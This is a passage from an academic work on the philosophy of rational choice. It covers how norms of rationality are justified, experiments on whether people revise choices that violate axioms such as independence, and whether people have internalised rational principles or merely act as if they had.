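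Spohn (2002), in *The Many Facets of the Theory of Rationality*, describes how the method applies to rationality, where the data are judgements about simple cases. For example, it is normally unreasonable to start shouting loudly, so a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken somewhere. It is also unreasonable for anyone who cares about money to accept bets that lose whatever happens. The "Dutch Book" argument combines this judgement with some seemingly innocent assumptions to conclude that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Critics can accept the conclusion, reject one of the assumptions, or try to undermine the judgement about the bets. Spohn stresses that theorists must try to systematise these judgements as far as possible, since a list of verdicts about separate cases would not be a theory.

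The demand that principles be systematic supports Savage, because independence settles a great many cases and he gave up only one judgement to keep it. But it doesn't prove him right, because Allais also had a systematic idea of rationality, and his did not require independence. Both men could reach reflective equilibrium while still disagreeing about independence, so anyone who wants a single norm must also say whose equilibrium counts.

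### Whether ordinary intuition fixes the norm

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), L. Jonathan Cohen argued that it cannot. He claimed that a normative theory of reasoning ultimately rests only on ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences. He also thought that psychologists must describe people's competence at reasoning, the ability that underlies their performance, by asking which inferences seem right, just as linguists describe a speaker's competence by asking which sentences sound right. If the norm and the description both come from the same intuitions, they cannot disagree, so experiments can reveal slips in people's performance but no fault in their competence.

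Cohen had to explain why so many experiments seemed to show otherwise. He thought that some of them produced illusions under special conditions, and that others tested education. In the remaining cases, he blamed the experimenters for misapplying a norm or choosing the wrong one. One of his examples was a problem in which 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the taxi was blue is

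(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

Most people answer 0.8. Cohen defended them by arguing that they may care about how reliable the witness is in this particular case, and that the number of green taxis in the city is not evidence about that.

Smokler (1990), in *Are theories of rationality empirically testable?*, points out that if rationality is an ideal, it is hard to see how observations could count against a theory of it. Cohen would reply that they count by revealing people's intuitions. The weak point in this reply is his comparison with language. If all competent speakers of a language accept a sentence, there is little left for them to be wrong about, whereas people who agree about how chance works can still all be wrong.

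Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had used this point against Goodman in 1980. Suppose a buyer knows that the port closes in one week out of five, at random, and has seen it stay open for ten weeks. He thinks a closure is overdue, puts its probability at one half and orders from Supplier B. His reason is that a long run of one outcome makes the other more likely. He reflects on this rule, which gamblers often follow, and finds that it agrees with all his judgements about dice, cards and ports. By Goodman's standard the rule is now justified. But the probability of a closure is still 0.2, and the buyer has given up an order with an expected utility of 82 for one worth 70. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the same mistake.

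A defender of Cohen can reply that the buyer hasn't reflected enough. His rule contradicts his belief that closures happen at random, so his equilibrium is narrow but not wide. Many gamblers do give up the rule when reminded that past rolls don't affect the next one. But this reply relies on probability theory and the port's records, so ordinary intuition alone no longer determines the norm. Stich and Nisbett proposed relying on the reflective equilibrium of experts instead. This would correct the buyer, but it wouldn't settle the Allais problem, because Savage and Allais were both experts and they disagreed.

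### Experiments that let people reconsider

Several experimenters have tested whether people stand by choices that violate the axioms once they understand the violation. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives choices designed to provoke violations, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite his work as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. However, they note that such early studies had small samples and weak incentives or none, and that the experimenters often guided people's reconsideration. People may change their answers out of politeness when a decision theorist has just explained an axiom to them.

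In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem with imaginary money. Those who had violated independence then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for the usual answers. When everyone chose again, few people changed their minds, and the usual answers were still the most common. As Nielsen and Rehbeck observe, this suggests that people do not simply do what they think the experimenter wants.

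Bayle and colleagues point to two large recent experiments that replicated the result. In one, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Sixty violated Savage's version of independence before reading an argument against their choices, and 61 did so afterwards. The total barely changed because similar numbers switched in each direction. Of the violators, who read Savage's argument, 53 per cent switched to obeying the principle. Of the larger group who had obeyed it, and so read Allais's argument, 36 per cent switched to the answers he defended. Before reading, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's answers and the opposite pair of choices, which neither argument supports. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators gave Allais's answers and only 11 made the opposite choices. Reflection made the violations more systematic, which is hard to explain if they were only careless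 errors.

Nielsen and Rehbeck used a different design and reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw eighteen rules for choosing between lotteries. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and participants knew only that the prizes ran from $0 to $30. Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity and independence. Another six were the opposites of these axioms, such as "if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, choose Z over X", and the rest were meaningless. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They then answered 33 lottery questions that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations of the axioms. Finally, the experimenters showed them every case in which their choices broke a rule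 they had selected. Participants could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave the conflict.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, more than 80 per cent of participants selected each axiom, while only about 11 per cent selected its opposite. But people who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not (in 30 and 24 per cent of the relevant choices, respectively). When participants saw these conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent and changed neither in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the standards of the people who make them.

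The results for independence are much weaker. In the laboratory, 83 per cent of participants selected it, and three quarters of them then broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence and its opposite online with 500 people. The table gives the share of conflicts that people resolved in each way.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
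|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Online participants who had selected the opposite of independence, a rule no theorist defends, changed their choices to fit it just as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Their revisions may show only that people tend to follow a rule when reminded that they said they wanted to.

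Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom, correcting for some people and some axioms contributing many more conflicts than others. They found that people revised their choices to fit an axiom more readily than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second axiom says that someone who chooses X from X, Y and Z should also choose X when only X and Y are available. They then tested this axiom on 451 new participants online. People who had broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. For ordinary independence, the laboratory sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the online figures make a large one unlikely.

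These experiments may disagree partly because they introduce axioms and choices in different orders. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, in which people endorse an abstract axiom before they see their own violations, with designs that start from the person's choices. Someone who selects independence as a pattern of coloured circles may not realise that it rules out their answers to the Allais problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, do not state the axioms. They ask people about investing for retirement in several ways, show them where their answers conflict and let them reconsider. This removes the pressure to agree with a rule, but participants never say whether they accept the principle that makes their answers conflict.

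### What a change of mind shows

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after somebody explained what was wrong with it. By this definition, people who change their choices to fit independence had chosen irrationally, and so had Savage in 1952. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that an adviser may be able to help someone who wants to satisfy independence by giving them an option they would not have picked. This is reasonable for clients who want to satisfy independence, but it gives no reason to impose the axiom on a client who drops it after seeing that it conflicts with their choices.

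It is harder to interpret a refusal to change. People may have rejected the axiom, but they may also have misunderstood the explanation, in which case Gilboa's test counts them as rational for a poor reason. They may also be tired. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants a dollar for choosing without a rule, people left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last. Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject independence as a norm and that it is too complicated for them to recognise their violations. These explanations compete, since people who cannot see that they are breaking a rule have not rejected it. Outright rejection does not fit the laboratory figures very well, because people left 47 per cent of their conflicts with independence unresolved, still endorsing the axiom while breaking it.

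If everyone accepted an axiom after reflection, that would show that the intuition behind it is widespread and persists when people see what the axiom implies. This would be some evidence for the axiom, and present results provide more such evidence for transitivity than for independence. Even unanimous acceptance would not prove an axiom correct, because the buyer who expected a port closure also accepted his rule after reflection.

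### Whether evidence can overturn a norm

In the episode that Guala calls "normative falsification", decision theorists were willing to drop the independence axiom but not transitivity, although people violate both. If violations alone could overturn a norm, transitivity should have been dropped too. The difference is that people often want to correct their violations of transitivity when somebody points them out, while many of Allais's followers defended their violations of independence. So Guala is right that something experimenters could observe contributed to the change, namely people's considered judgements about their choices, but theorists still had to decide how much weight those judgements deserved.

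Spohn allows another way for evidence to inform norms. He notes that we use the theory of rationality both to criticise and to explain what people do. For example, we may explain why a student left a lecture early by saying that she wanted to make a phone call at half past eleven and would rather miss the end than disturb the class. This explanation assumes that her beliefs and preferences guided her action rationally. But if people are rational by nature, telling them to be rational seems pointless.

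Spohn answers that the theory describes people only approximately. Tiredness, habit, drugs and errors in calculation interfere with their reasoning, and criticism can reduce the interference, even if the critic only shouts "pay attention!" Criticism can also draw on information that the person lacks. Suppose a buyer holds three beliefs about delivery times that cannot all be true, but has never considered them together. Under the normative theory, this combination is irrational whether or not he has noticed the contradiction, but an empirical theory must account for whether he has noticed it, because this affects what he will do next. Spohn concludes that the gap between the norm and the description can never close completely.

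Spohn nevertheless thinks the normative and descriptive theories form a unity. Theorists first seek a reflective equilibrium for the norm. Psychologists then take the norm as an idealised starting point and add theories of the disturbing factors until the whole account fits the evidence. If no corrections produce a satisfactory account, theorists may go back and change the norm. Spohn's example is the Allais problem, where many people violate Savage's theory and remain untroubled when someone explains the violation to them. He thinks this could shake our confidence in the theory, but that the norm usually guides the psychology and seldom has to change to fit it.

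His example is more convincing than the general procedure. If people remain untroubled after hearing the explanation, they are expressing a judgement about what is reasonable, and such judgements are part of the evidence for a norm. A poor fit between the norm and people's behaviour is not evidence of this kind. A psychologist might predict gamblers' bets very well by assuming that they expect runs to end, but this would be no reason to call the bets rational. Spohn also infers from his account that psychology cannot become purely empirical while it explains people by their beliefs and desires. He admits that he has no argument in principle against a future psychology that does without them, though he thinks it very unlikely.

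### From "is" to "ought" in psychology

In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), Elqayam and Evans argued that psychologists often infer how people should reason from how they do reason. One of their examples was Wason's card experiment. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Logic requires turning the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people turn the A alone, or the A and the 4. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater later showed that if the properties in such a rule are rare, turning the 4 is on average more informative than turning the 7. Their model predicts the popular choices, and some psychologists took this as evidence that information theory, not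 logic, is the right standard for the task.

Elqayam and Evans object that a model's success in predicting people's answers cannot show that those answers are right. That inference needs the premise that people mostly reason as they should. Evolution does not guarantee this, because natural selection favours habits that help people survive and reproduce, and such habits can produce false beliefs. Elqayam and Evans therefore advise psychologists to describe reasoning without evaluating it. Oaksford and Chater can reply that they need a standard of good performance to explain why a way of reasoning succeeds in everyday life. That reply justifies using a norm as a research tool, but it does not establish which norm people ought to follow.

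Reflective equilibrium doesn't have to commit the same error, because it doesn't have to start from the fact that people have certain intuitions. When Savage reasoned about the tickets, he started from the claim that the common tickets should make no difference, not from the fact that he believed it. That claim is already about what he ought to do. Someone who surveys other people's intuitions, as Cohen would have us do, does start from a fact about what people think. That fact bears on the norm only if there is some reason to believe that people are good judges of the matter. One reason to doubt that they are is that judgements about gambles can change with the wording, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

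Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed a way to decide whose judgements to trust. Slovic and Tversky had suggested that people who understand a sound axiom better should be readier to accept it, so Stanovich and West looked at whether more able reasoners tend to give the answers that a norm recommends. Elqayam and Evans regard this as another inference from "is" to "ought", since able people can share a mistake. The method seems to give more useful evidence than a simple headcount, though it is fallible, and the evidence does not clearly favour independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants ten questions that test whether people check an answer that comes easily to mind. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 per cent against 17 per cent). Participants with above-average scores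 were about as likely to drop it (30 per cent) as to change their choices (27 per cent).

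## The hypothesis that agents have internalised the principles

On the causal reading, an agent has internalised a principle of rationality if changing the principle inside the agent would change its choices. An agent can choose rationally every time without having internalised any such principle.

Anyone who claims that an agent has internalised a principle has to specify which one. Suppose the purchasing agent gives every supplier a score and orders from the one with the highest. Its preferences will be transitive because the order of numbers is transitive, but nothing in the agent checks for transitivity. It has internalised the scoring rule, and transitivity is a by-product. An agent that reliably obeys the axioms might therefore contain the axioms, the formula for expected utility, or some other rule that gives the same answers.

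### Consulted rules, built-in rules and mere conformity

Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, describe two ways in which a rule can govern a process. A general-purpose computer stores a program and applies it, so it represents the rules it follows. A mechanical calculator has gears that carry out an algorithm for addition, but no part of it represents that algorithm. Both machines contain the rule, whereas something could give the right sums without containing it. Devitt and Roberts are writing about rules of inference, but the distinction applies equally to rules of choice.

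An agent cannot consult a rule for everything it does. Lewis Carroll showed why in an 1895 story about Achilles and a tortoise. Whenever Achilles uses a rule to draw a conclusion, the tortoise insists on writing that rule down as a further premise, so the list never ends and Achilles never reaches his conclusion. Devitt and Roberts point out that a computer can apply its stored rules only because other rules, which it does not represent, are built into its hardware. Similarly, a buyer who looks up the formula for expected utility must at some point apply it without looking up how.

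Suppose three purchasing agents all order from Supplier A, which has an expected utility of 82, compared with 70 for Supplier B. The first is a human buyer who follows a manual containing the formula for expected utility. The second is a machine with circuits that multiply and add, but no stored statement of the formula. The third is a program that looks up its orders in a list an engineer calculated a year ago.

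| Agent | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a manual | Replace the formula with "choose the supplier whose worst outcome is best" | The buyer switches to B, whose worst outcome is 70 against A's 10, and changes other orders to match |
| Machine with circuits | Disable the circuit that weights outcomes by probability | The machine switches to B, whose outcomes add up to 140 against A's 110, and ignores probabilities in all its orders |
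| Program with a list | Change one entry in the list | One order changes and the rest stay the same |

Changing the facts is often easier than changing the agent. If the probability that the port stays open falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the expected utility of ordering from A falls to 64. Once the buyer and the machine have the new probability, they will switch to B, but the program will keep ordering from A until the engineer recalculates the list. The formula helped to produce the program's orders through the engineer, who has internalised it, but the program itself only conforms to it.

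The test with the manual can mislead in two ways. A buyer may order out of habit and cite the manual only when somebody asks, so rewriting it will change only what the buyer says. Endorsing a principle is poor evidence of being governed by it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke the axioms they had selected about as often as other people did. Or the buyer may have practised the formula so much that they no longer need the manual. Devitt and Roberts give the example of an athlete who learns a high-jump technique from written instructions, practises until the movements are automatic, and may then forget the instructions. Changing how such a buyer orders would require retraining, because rewriting the manual would have no effect.

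### Güth and Kliemt's case against the causal reading

Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, argue that rational choice models cannot describe the true causes of human behaviour. Economists usually reply that people need not think as the models assume, as long as they behave as if they maximised utility. Güth and Kliemt doubt that people do this everywhere. If people did, it would be an astonishing fact that needed explaining, and saying "as if" does not explain it.

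Early in the twentieth century, the economist Joseph Schumpeter called rational conduct a fiction, but thought it close to the truth wherever long experience had eliminated badly adapted behaviour. A peasant, he wrote, sells his calf as cunningly as a member of the stock exchange sells his shares. Güth and Kliemt reply that in such cases long experience explains the apparent maximisation, rather than maximisation explaining the behaviour. Where people lack that experience, the fiction is not close to the truth.

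This reply shows that we cannot infer an internalised principle from successful predictions, but people may still have internalised one. How the peasant acquired his skill does not settle how it works now. Experience may have taught him a fixed habit, such as refusing the first two offers, or it may have taught him to weigh each offer against the chance of a better one, which would let him adjust quickly when the market changed. Güth and Kliemt also deny that people's choices come from conscious and intentional maximisation. That counts against a rule that people consult, but a built-in rule need not be conscious.

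Their objection is harder to answer when the best choice depends on what someone else will do. They use the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players choose separately and earn money only if their choices match. In each cell, Player 1's payment comes first.

| | Player 2 chooses first option | Player 2 chooses second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses first option** | $10, $20 | $0, $0 |
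| **Player 1 chooses second option** | $0, $0 | $20, $10 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Leaving aside random choices, this game has two equilibria, one where both players choose their first option and one where both choose their second. A player who wants to maximise cannot tell from that aim alone which equilibrium to expect.

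Güth and Kliemt imagine an instructor who brings both players into a room, shows them the table and gives them a theory of rational play that recommends the first option to both. The players then go to separate rooms and choose. Each knows that the other heard the same theory, so each has a reason to follow it. Güth and Kliemt accept that a rational choice explanation of the players' behaviour would probably be very close to the truth.

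The players in this example consult a rule, and the instructor could confirm this by recommending the second option instead and seeing whether they switch. To test whether they are also thinking about the payments, the instructor could recommend the first option to Player 1 and the second to Player 2. If both players simply obeyed, they would earn nothing, so a player who wanted the money and expected the other to comply would ignore the recommendation.

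Without an instructor, the players need some other reason to expect the same equilibrium. Game theorists have proposed general theories of equilibrium selection, which pick one equilibrium in each game. For such a theory to explain what the players do, they would have to have it in their minds, which Güth and Kliemt find absurd if taken literally. In the battle of the sexes, the theory would have to include an odd instruction such as to choose whichever option is numbered 1. They allow that players may coordinate by a signal they both know, or by choosing an option that stands out.

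So although players may well maximise given what they expect of each other, the principles of rationality do not explain those expectations.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The players do not expect to meet again. Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first tested the game experimentally in 1982.

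Suppose the sum is $30. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this will offer the smallest possible amount. Güth and Kliemt report that responders often reject offers of up to a third of the sum ($10 here). Most proposers offer half, and nearly all responders accept.

Proposers may still be selfish. A proposer who offers $10 keeps $20 if the responder accepts, while one who offers an equal split almost certainly keeps $15. So if more than a quarter of responders would reject $10, the equal split earns more on average. In reward allocation games, two people earn money by working together and one of them then divides it. Few people take everything, and fear of rejection cannot explain this because the other person has no say. People usually divide the money in proportion to the work each person did, or equally if the work was trivial.

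Rejecting an offer does not violate the axioms. A responder may prefer getting nothing to getting $5 while a stranger gets $25, and such preferences can be complete and transitive. The experiments therefore count against the combination of two assumptions, that people maximise utility and that their utility depends only on their own money. Economists have mostly kept the first assumption and changed the second. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality, so their utility rises with their own share and falls with the gap between the two shares.

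In a simple version, utility equals the player's own share minus the gap:

u = own share − |own share − other share|

A responder offered $8 of the $30 faces a gap of $14. Accepting gives a utility of 8 − 14 = −6 and rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects. At $10 the responder is indifferent, and at $12 accepting is better, with a utility of 6. The formula reproduces the threshold of one third, and it implies that someone who alone decides how to divide the money will divide it equally.

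Güth and Kliemt grant that inequality aversion applies to both roles and to several games, so it wasn't introduced merely to explain one result. They object that unequal divisions could be rarer than selfishness predicts even if nobody wanted to avoid inequality. Unless there is independent evidence of such a desire, citing it is like explaining why opium makes people sleepy by its power to cause sleep. Responders who reject low offers may be angry and want to punish the proposer. Anger would not explain why people share when they alone decide the division, but a wish not to disappoint the other person might. Güth and Kliemt see no reason to assume that people in different roles have the same motive.

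Reward allocation games strengthen this objection. If one person did two thirds of the work, people tend to give that person $20 of the $30. The formula above never favours this division. If the weight on the gap is above one half, the person dividing the money prefers an equal split, and if it is lower, they prefer to take everything. A theorist can fix this by measuring inequality relative to work, but without separate evidence the new formula would again only describe the observations. To distinguish aversion to inequality from anger, an experimenter could have a computer draw the offers at random. A responder who dislikes inequality should still reject $5, but one who rejects low offers to punish greed should accept it, because nobody chose the offer.

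### Looking at the process

Güth and Kliemt suggest several ways to study how people reach their decisions. Experimenters can ask players to think aloud and have two experts classify the recordings independently. They can replace each player with a pair who discuss the decision by computer, doubling the sum so each person earns as much as before. They can also use Mouselab, a program that hides information in boxes on a screen and records which boxes a player opens.

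What people say about their decisions is weak evidence, because they may invent the reasons afterwards. Mouselab provides better evidence by recording which boxes of information players open on a screen. In a game with several stages, a fully rational player works backwards, predicting what will happen at the last stage before deciding what to do at the first. Güth and Kliemt report that players often leave the boxes about later stages closed, although they could easily open them. Someone who has not looked at the later payments cannot be reasoning backwards from them. This rules out only backward reasoning in games with several stages, and a player who ignores the later stages may still maximise over the stages they have looked at.

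Following Herbert Simon, Güth and Kliemt suggest that people look for a result that meets their aspirations rather than maximise. A responder might aspire to $12 and reject anything less. A proposer might reason that a large share is desirable, that an offer of $15 is safe and that $10 is about the least a responder will accept, and then either play safe or take the risk. Güth and Kliemt admit that they have little evidence for this sequence beyond its plausibility. The proposer also weighs a gain against the chance of losing it, roughly as an expected utility maximiser does, but without the numbers. The two accounts lead to different predictions if the experimenter raises the amount the proposer can gain by taking the risk, for instance by paying a bonus for every accepted offer of $10. Once the bonus is large enough, a maximiser must switch from $15 to $10, but a proposer who is satisfied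 with the result of offering $15 need not.

### Whether prediction is enough for an explanation

Many economists are untroubled by evidence of this kind because they study markets rather than individuals. Herfeld has argued that economics needs only minimal assumptions about individuals, since their departures from rationality cancel out in the aggregate. Harbecke, in *Rational Choice Theory between Causation and Explanation*, replies that even if she is right about prediction, predicting a phenomenon accurately is not enough to explain it. An explanation must identify the mechanism, the organised parts and activities that produce the phenomenon.

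Harbecke argues that if economists ignore mechanisms, they could apply their theory even to rational stones, which "decide" to lie still because this maximises their utility. The theory would also fit absurd accounts of people, such as that shoppers buy things to please a future economist who will study their purchases, or that buying fills them with grief and they do it to hurt themselves. These accounts predict the same purchases as the ordinary one. Each describes how the purchases could have come about, but we can only learn how they actually did from evidence about psychology.

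The claim that departures cancel out is doubtful. Random errors in opposite directions may cancel, but people who reject low offers all depart from selfish maximisation in the same direction, so averaging over a larger group would not make their behaviour look more selfish.

Harbecke agrees with Güth and Kliemt that a successful as-if model does not explain behaviour, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Güth and Kliemt want economists to stop using maximisation as their basic explanation even before they have a replacement. Harbecke wants to keep the theory and ground it in psychology and neuroscience. He notes that behavioural economists mostly add terms to the utility function or to the constraints on choice, and he expects their work to extend rational choice theory rather than replace it.

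But Güth and Kliemt object to adding terms to the utility function in the case of inequality aversion. A new term describes a mechanism only if it corresponds to something in the person, and a better fit to people's choices does not show that it does. Harbecke's programme can succeed, but only if researchers also measure the added motive by some means other than fitting choices.

### Competence and performance

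A defender of the causal reading can also say that people have internalised the principles but apply them imperfectly. In Cohen's terms, their mistakes are errors of performance rather than competence. A mechanical calculator with a sticking gear still has the rules of addition built in, although it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Perhaps the purchasing agent likewise has a consistent ranking built in and prefers C to A only when it is short of time.

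This defence is worth taking seriously only when the person offering it specifies which interference causes the errors. If the cause is a shortage of time, the cycle should disappear when the agent has more time or fewer suppliers to compare. If someone attributes every violation to performance, whatever the conditions, no evidence could refute the claim.

By this standard, the defence works better for transitivity than for independence. Bayle and colleagues confirmed that people readily correct violations of transitivity, as we would expect if the violations were slips. But if people had a hidden competence in applying independence, reflecting on the Allais problem should have brought it out, and it did not.

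### Bayesian and resource-rational accounts

Psychologists who use models of rationality differ in how much they claim about what goes on in the mind. David Marr distinguished the computational level of explanation (what problem a system solves and why its solution is a good one) from the algorithmic level (the steps it takes). A computational-level theory can be correct about a system that never calculates a probability. But many researchers in Bayesian cognitive science make the stronger claim that the brain's computations at least approximately follow the rules of probability.

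Perception shows the difference. Suppose you judge the width of a block by sight and touch. Sight suggests 50 millimetres, with a typical error of 1, and touch suggests 56, with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best estimate weights each sense by one divided by the square of its error. The weights are 1 for sight and ¼ for touch, so sight counts for 80 per cent of the total:

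0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 51.2

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported in 2002 that people combine sight and touch in a statistically optimal way. But if the optimal weights for the two senses were 80 and 20 per cent, a brain that had settled on those weights by trial and error would give the same answer without representing the errors in each sense. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) therefore argue that near-ideal performance is only weak evidence for a Bayesian process. They describe a process that combines such cues almost ideally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory.

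They recommend testing for transfer, which is the ability to handle a new task, or a familiar task in new surroundings, without learning it first. In the example, an experimenter could blur the block until sight is no more accurate than touch. If the two readings stay the same, a Bayesian observer who registers the blur will weight the senses equally and answer 53. Someone with fixed weights will keep answering 51.2 until practice changes the weights. Transfer cannot rule out every alternative, since the brain might contain a simple rule to trust blurred sight less. However, such a rule is unlikely to give the right weight for every degree of blur.

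Resource-rational analysis, developed by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, instead assumes that thinking takes time and effort, and that the mind uses whatever procedure gives the best results after accounting for both. The researcher specifies the problem and the mind's limits, works out the best procedure within those limits, and compares it with what people do.

Nick Chater and others have proposed that people approximate probabilities by imagining a few possible outcomes. Suppose a buyer imagines a single scenario, in which the port is open with probability 0.8, and picks the supplier who does best in it. The buyer will order from A four times out of five and from B the rest of the time. On average the orders are worth

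0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 70 = 79.6

This is 2.4 less than the buyer would get by always ordering from A. If the time and effort of a full calculation are worth more than 2.4, imagining one scenario is the better procedure. If the order were ten times as large, the buyer would lose 24 by using the shortcut, so a resource-rational buyer should think harder about large orders.

On this account, the buyer has internalised a shortcut rather than the formula for expected utility. The buyer doesn't work out whether the shortcut is worth using, because that would also take time and effort. (Computer scientists who design programs for limited hardware face a similar problem, which they call bounded optimality.) Something else, such as learning or evolution, must have given the buyer a good shortcut, and Güth and Kliemt would say that this is what needs explaining. They could also repeat their complaint about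 inequality aversion, because a researcher who is free to decide how much time and effort thinking takes can make many procedures look optimal. The account is much more convincing if the researcher measures these separately, for example by timing people.

### Learning to choose rationally from other people

If people have internalised a principle of rational choice, they may have learned it from their community. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, which treats rational choice as a cultural technology, proposes a mechanism. It models a person as an actor whose brain contains a network that works like a large language model. The network predicts what someone like that person would do, and the person does it.

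Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. Seeing them brings back memories that she is hungry and that she likes apples. The network then completes the pattern by predicting what Alice does next, without comparing the utilities of the two fruits. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple, so she eats it, and the event is added to her memories. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana.

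A person can make a more complicated decision by answering a series of such questions. In one series, they ask what the options are, what would follow from each and which has the highest expected value. In another, they ask what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are and what such a person does here. According to the theory, the choice between the two series is also a learned pattern. A buyer may calculate expected values at work, because that is what buyers do, but choose a birthday present by asking what a good friend would give.

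New buyers would first hold the procedure as an explicit rule that they have to recall each time. With enough repetition, it would become part of the network's connections and work automatically, as the athlete's technique did. *A Theory of Appropriateness* describes a thought experiment that could show how far people depend on remembered examples. Suppose we replaced a proportion of a buyer's memories of colleagues calculating expected values with memories of colleagues choosing the cheapest supplier. A buyer who follows precedent should become more likely to choose the cheapest supplier as that proportion increases, while one for whom the procedure has become automatic should change more slowly. Nobody can edit human memories like this, but an experimenter can easily edit the examples in a language model's prompt.

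A more practical test is distraction. Reciting a string of digits interferes with explicit step-by-step reasoning but has less effect on habits. If a buyer's orders still follow expected value while the buyer recites digits, the buyer has probably internalised the procedure and no longer consults it.

This account makes Güth and Kliemt's problem about equilibrium selection easier to solve. A community can teach arbitrary conventions, such as driving on the left, whereas it would be strange if every rational mind contained an equally arbitrary principle in favour of options numbered 1. To follow a convention, a person needs only to have seen others follow it. In *Bounded Rationality and Theory Absorption*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) themselves describe people as guided by theories that predict events and prescribe actions, and that people can revise when the results disappoint them.

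People who learn a theory of their own behaviour may change that behaviour. An observer who tells Player 2 what Player 1 will do has to allow for Player 2's response, and then for Player 1's response to that. The instructor's theory in the battle of the sexes remains accurate after the players learn it because it recommends an equilibrium, so players who believe it have a reason to do what it predicts.

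The paper also claims that pattern completion is simpler than rational choice theory, because one mechanism replaces both the drive to maximise and the utility function. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because a network that can complete any pattern is compatible with almost any choice until somebody specifies what it has learned. The theorist therefore has to specify a culture, just as the economist has to specify a utility function. Güth and Kliemt's demand for independent evidence applies to both specifications.

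The causal reading is compatible with agents having learned the principles from other people. Suppose a buyer has learned from colleagues to weight outcomes by their probabilities, and would order differently if the colleagues had taught a different rule. That buyer has internalised the formula, whether or not the brain has a mechanism for maximising utility. But a rational choice explanation would then hold only for people with similar training, in situations where they have learned to use the formula.

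## Prediction without causes and interpretation that presupposes rationality

Forecasters who take the as-if reading are not troubled by evidence that people have not internalised the principles of rationality. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of this attitude in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that we should judge a theory only by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that its assumptions need not be realistic. He even expected an important theory's assumptions to be descriptively false, because such a theory predicts a great deal while leaving out most of the circumstances.

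### Friedman's case for as-if models

Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he estimates the angles by eye and solves the equations of motion before each shot. Nobody thinks he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots differed much from those solutions. Similarly, leaves on a tree grow roughly as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get. Firms, Friedman claimed, behave as if they calculated how to maximise their expected returns.

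Güth and Kliemt complain that saying "as if" does not explain why such predictions succeed. But Friedman did offer an explanation for firms. A firm may set its prices by habit or guesswork, but if its results are far from those of a maximiser, it will lose money and survive only with continued subsidies.

He also accepted that an as-if hypothesis holds only in some circumstances. A body falling from rest in a vacuum covers the distance

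s = ½gt²

where t is the time in seconds and g is about 32 feet per second per second. A compact ball dropped from a roof behaves almost as if it were in a vacuum, and falls about 64 feet in two seconds. A feather does not, and neither does a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, which soon stops accelerating. Friedman concluded that a hypothesis must include a statement of where it works, and that scientists will keep revising this statement as they gain experience.

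### When the conditions change

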